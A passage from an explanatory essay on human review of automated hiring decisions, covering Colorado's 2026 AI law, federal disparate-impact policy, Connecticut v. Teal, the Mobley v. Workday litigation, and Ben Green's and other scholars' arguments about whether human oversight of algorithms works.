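All five laws would cover the rejections, but only if someone shows that the manager merely glanced at them. An employer that describes its process as "a manager reviews every applicant" could sincerely believe that three of the laws don't apply to it, as many of the British employers who spoke to the ICO did.

Colorado's law replaced a stricter one from 2024 that had never taken effect. The legal news site Mondaq reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The earlier law would have required employers to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while the new one concentrates on notice and disclosure, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. An employer must tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making software. If the employer rejects someone,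 it must explain the software's role and how to correct inaccurate data or request "meaningful human review". The law firm Littler adds that employers must keep records for three years. Developers must supply instructions for human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

Colorado has therefore moved from trying to prevent unequal outcomes to letting rejected people request a review. They can do so only when a review is reasonable, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Workforce Bulletin, a legal blog for employers. The state's ordinary ban on discrimination still applies. The new law also gives employers a reason to reduce the software's influence, or at least to say that they have. Proskauer, a law firm, advises employers to consider changes that would keep their tools from materially influencing decisions.

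Colorado's law may not be enforced when it first takes effect. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state had suspended enforcement after the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court, and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October about detailed rules. Zweifel-Keegan, writing in late November, still gave 1 January as the deadline for employers.

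### Federal policy on adverse impact

While these states add rules, the US government is withdrawing from enforcement against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to avoid using disparate-impact liability wherever possible and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. It also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

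Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, but they rarely have the selection data to prove a case. An EEOC investigation could have obtained that data for them.

An older Supreme Court ruling, *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), also limits how far human review can protect an employer. In that case, 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The employer then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones. The Court held that this overall result did not excuse the test, because the Black candidates who failed it had lost their chance to compete. By that logic, an employer whose software screens out too many women can't defend itself by pointing to managers who favour women at the interview.

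In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), the Court decided that people can also challenge the effects of managers' subjective judgements. Title VII therefore applies whether the disparity arises in the software's screening or in the manager's choice.

### Mobley v. Workday

A case in California is testing whether Title VII applies to software vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

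Workday's main defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. The federal laws apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. According to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but allowed most of the amended version to go ahead that July.

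Lin explained why in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). A vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, she wrote, a spreadsheet's maker is not an agent when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, because the employer supplied the rule. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

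Lin also worried about a gap like the one in the SCHUFA case. She described a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them what it does. The employers would not be guilty of intentional discrimination, because they wouldn't know. If the vendor weren't an agent, apparently nobody would be liable. In the same order she dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intentionally discriminated, so the federal case now concerns the software's effects.

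Human review became central in 2025, when Mobley asked to notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. Workday said that its software did not make recommendations because it could not reject anyone unless the employer took part. Lin disagreed in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She wrote that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting someone automatically. If the software rated an applicant's skills a "low" match, it could count as having declined to recommend them, even if a manager then made the choice.

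Lin provisionally let the group go ahead. It covers people aged 40 or over whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, but not recommended, since September 2020. The employer must also have received the result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. She reasoned that the main question, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, is the same for everyone, however much weight each employer gave the system's results. The alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants seeking a court order to stop the practice don't have to show that they would have got the job, though those seeking damages may have to.

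The research supports only part of this reasoning, because the size of the disadvantage depends on how closely managers follow the recommendations. An employer that switched on the feature but ignored its recommendations would have caused no disparity.

Two rulings in 2026 left Workday in the case. In March, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. Bussing argued in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that this order changed little. In June, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether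 or not its customers are liable. The June order also allowed a claim that the software treats signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, as reasons to reject people, Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the group. It also says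 the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't.

That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. We can't tell from a few plaintiffs' experiences whether the software made rejection more likely. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at employers that enabled the features and at those that didn't. Employers chose whether to enable them, so even that test would be imperfect, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age.

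Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. So far she has decided that a vendor can be liable under these laws even if its customers make the final choice. She has not decided whether Workday acted as its customers' agent, whether its software disadvantages anyone, or whether the recruiters' own decisions caused the rejections.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that such policies are mistaken in principle. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required oversight to be meaningful. All of them relied on people to oversee algorithms effectively. Green reviewed the evidence and concluded that people mostly can't, because they fail to judge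 when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they override it.

Green argues that these policies not only fail but also do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable. When a government knows that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased, the obvious response is not to use it, but promising that a person will check every decision makes it easier to use anyway. One example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a disputed risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it.

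Oversight also lets the people who built or bought the algorithm blame the person who approved its output, although that person may have had little chance of spotting the error. Madeleine Clare Elish has compared people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the rest of the car. In hiring, a recruiter with an afternoon to review 500 applications could be blamed for a bias that only statistical analysis would reveal.

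Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", which is the kind of defence Green predicts. Lin has not accepted it so far, which suggests that courts can stop a vendor from passing all the blame to reviewers. Local Law 144 fits Green's argument better, because under it employers can treat human discretion as a reason not to test the software.

Green wrote about governments, and the evidence from hiring is less one-sided. Jobindex's recruiters removed about half of the disparity in their recommender's top choices. Green's proposal allows for such cases, because an agency could use an algorithm if it justified using one at all and showed evidence that any human oversight it relied on worked. The public would be able to review the proposal before the agency could go ahead. If employers faced the same rule, many would have no such evidence, though Jobindex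 could use its records.

Applying this to private companies would be harder, because the public has no vote on which software an employer buys. Institutional checks can also fail. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside audit of the software rather than relying on individual reviewers to find bias, but few employers published audits and the city rarely intervened.

### Reasons for human review other than reducing bias

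Some defenders of human review accept much of the evidence against it but think Green judges it by too narrow a standard. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several purposes a person can serve besides correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, treating people with dignity and taking responsibility. They argue that lawmakers often don't say which purpose they intend, and so don't give the person what the job requires.

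One purpose of human review is to consider each case individually. Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that an algorithm assesses people by generalising from others like them, whereas justice can require someone to consider facts that no general rule anticipated. For example, if software marks down everyone with a two-year gap in employment, a reviewer who learns that an applicant spent those years recovering from cancer can disregard the gap, even if the rule works well on average.

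The same freedom lets a reviewer excuse the gap for an applicant they like but not for another with the same history. Attention to individuals can therefore increase a disparity, and an employer would need to compare reviewers' exceptions across groups to find out whether it has. This attention also takes time, and the manager in the earlier example gave that time to only 40 of 500 applicants.

Another purpose of human review is to give applicants a person who can hear their objections. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge decisions about them as well as receive an explanation. An applicant who asks for a review can point out mistakes that nobody else would notice, such as a wrong date or a misread qualification, so the reviewer can correct them without having to find them alone.

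Few applicants know enough to object. A woman who receives a rejection can't see that the software ranked women lower in general. Suppose it wrongly rejects 100 women, ten of them ask for a review, and the reviewer agrees with half of those. Only five of the 100 get another chance. Even then, the employer may have already filled the job, since a review under Colorado's law comes after the rejection.

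The remaining argument for human review is that someone must be answerable for the decision. An employer can question or dismiss a recruiter, and a court can make a recruiter, but not a ranking model, testify about a rejection. Connecticut addresses this problem more directly. According to Mills, its law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, which keeps them responsible whether or not anyone reviewed the decision.
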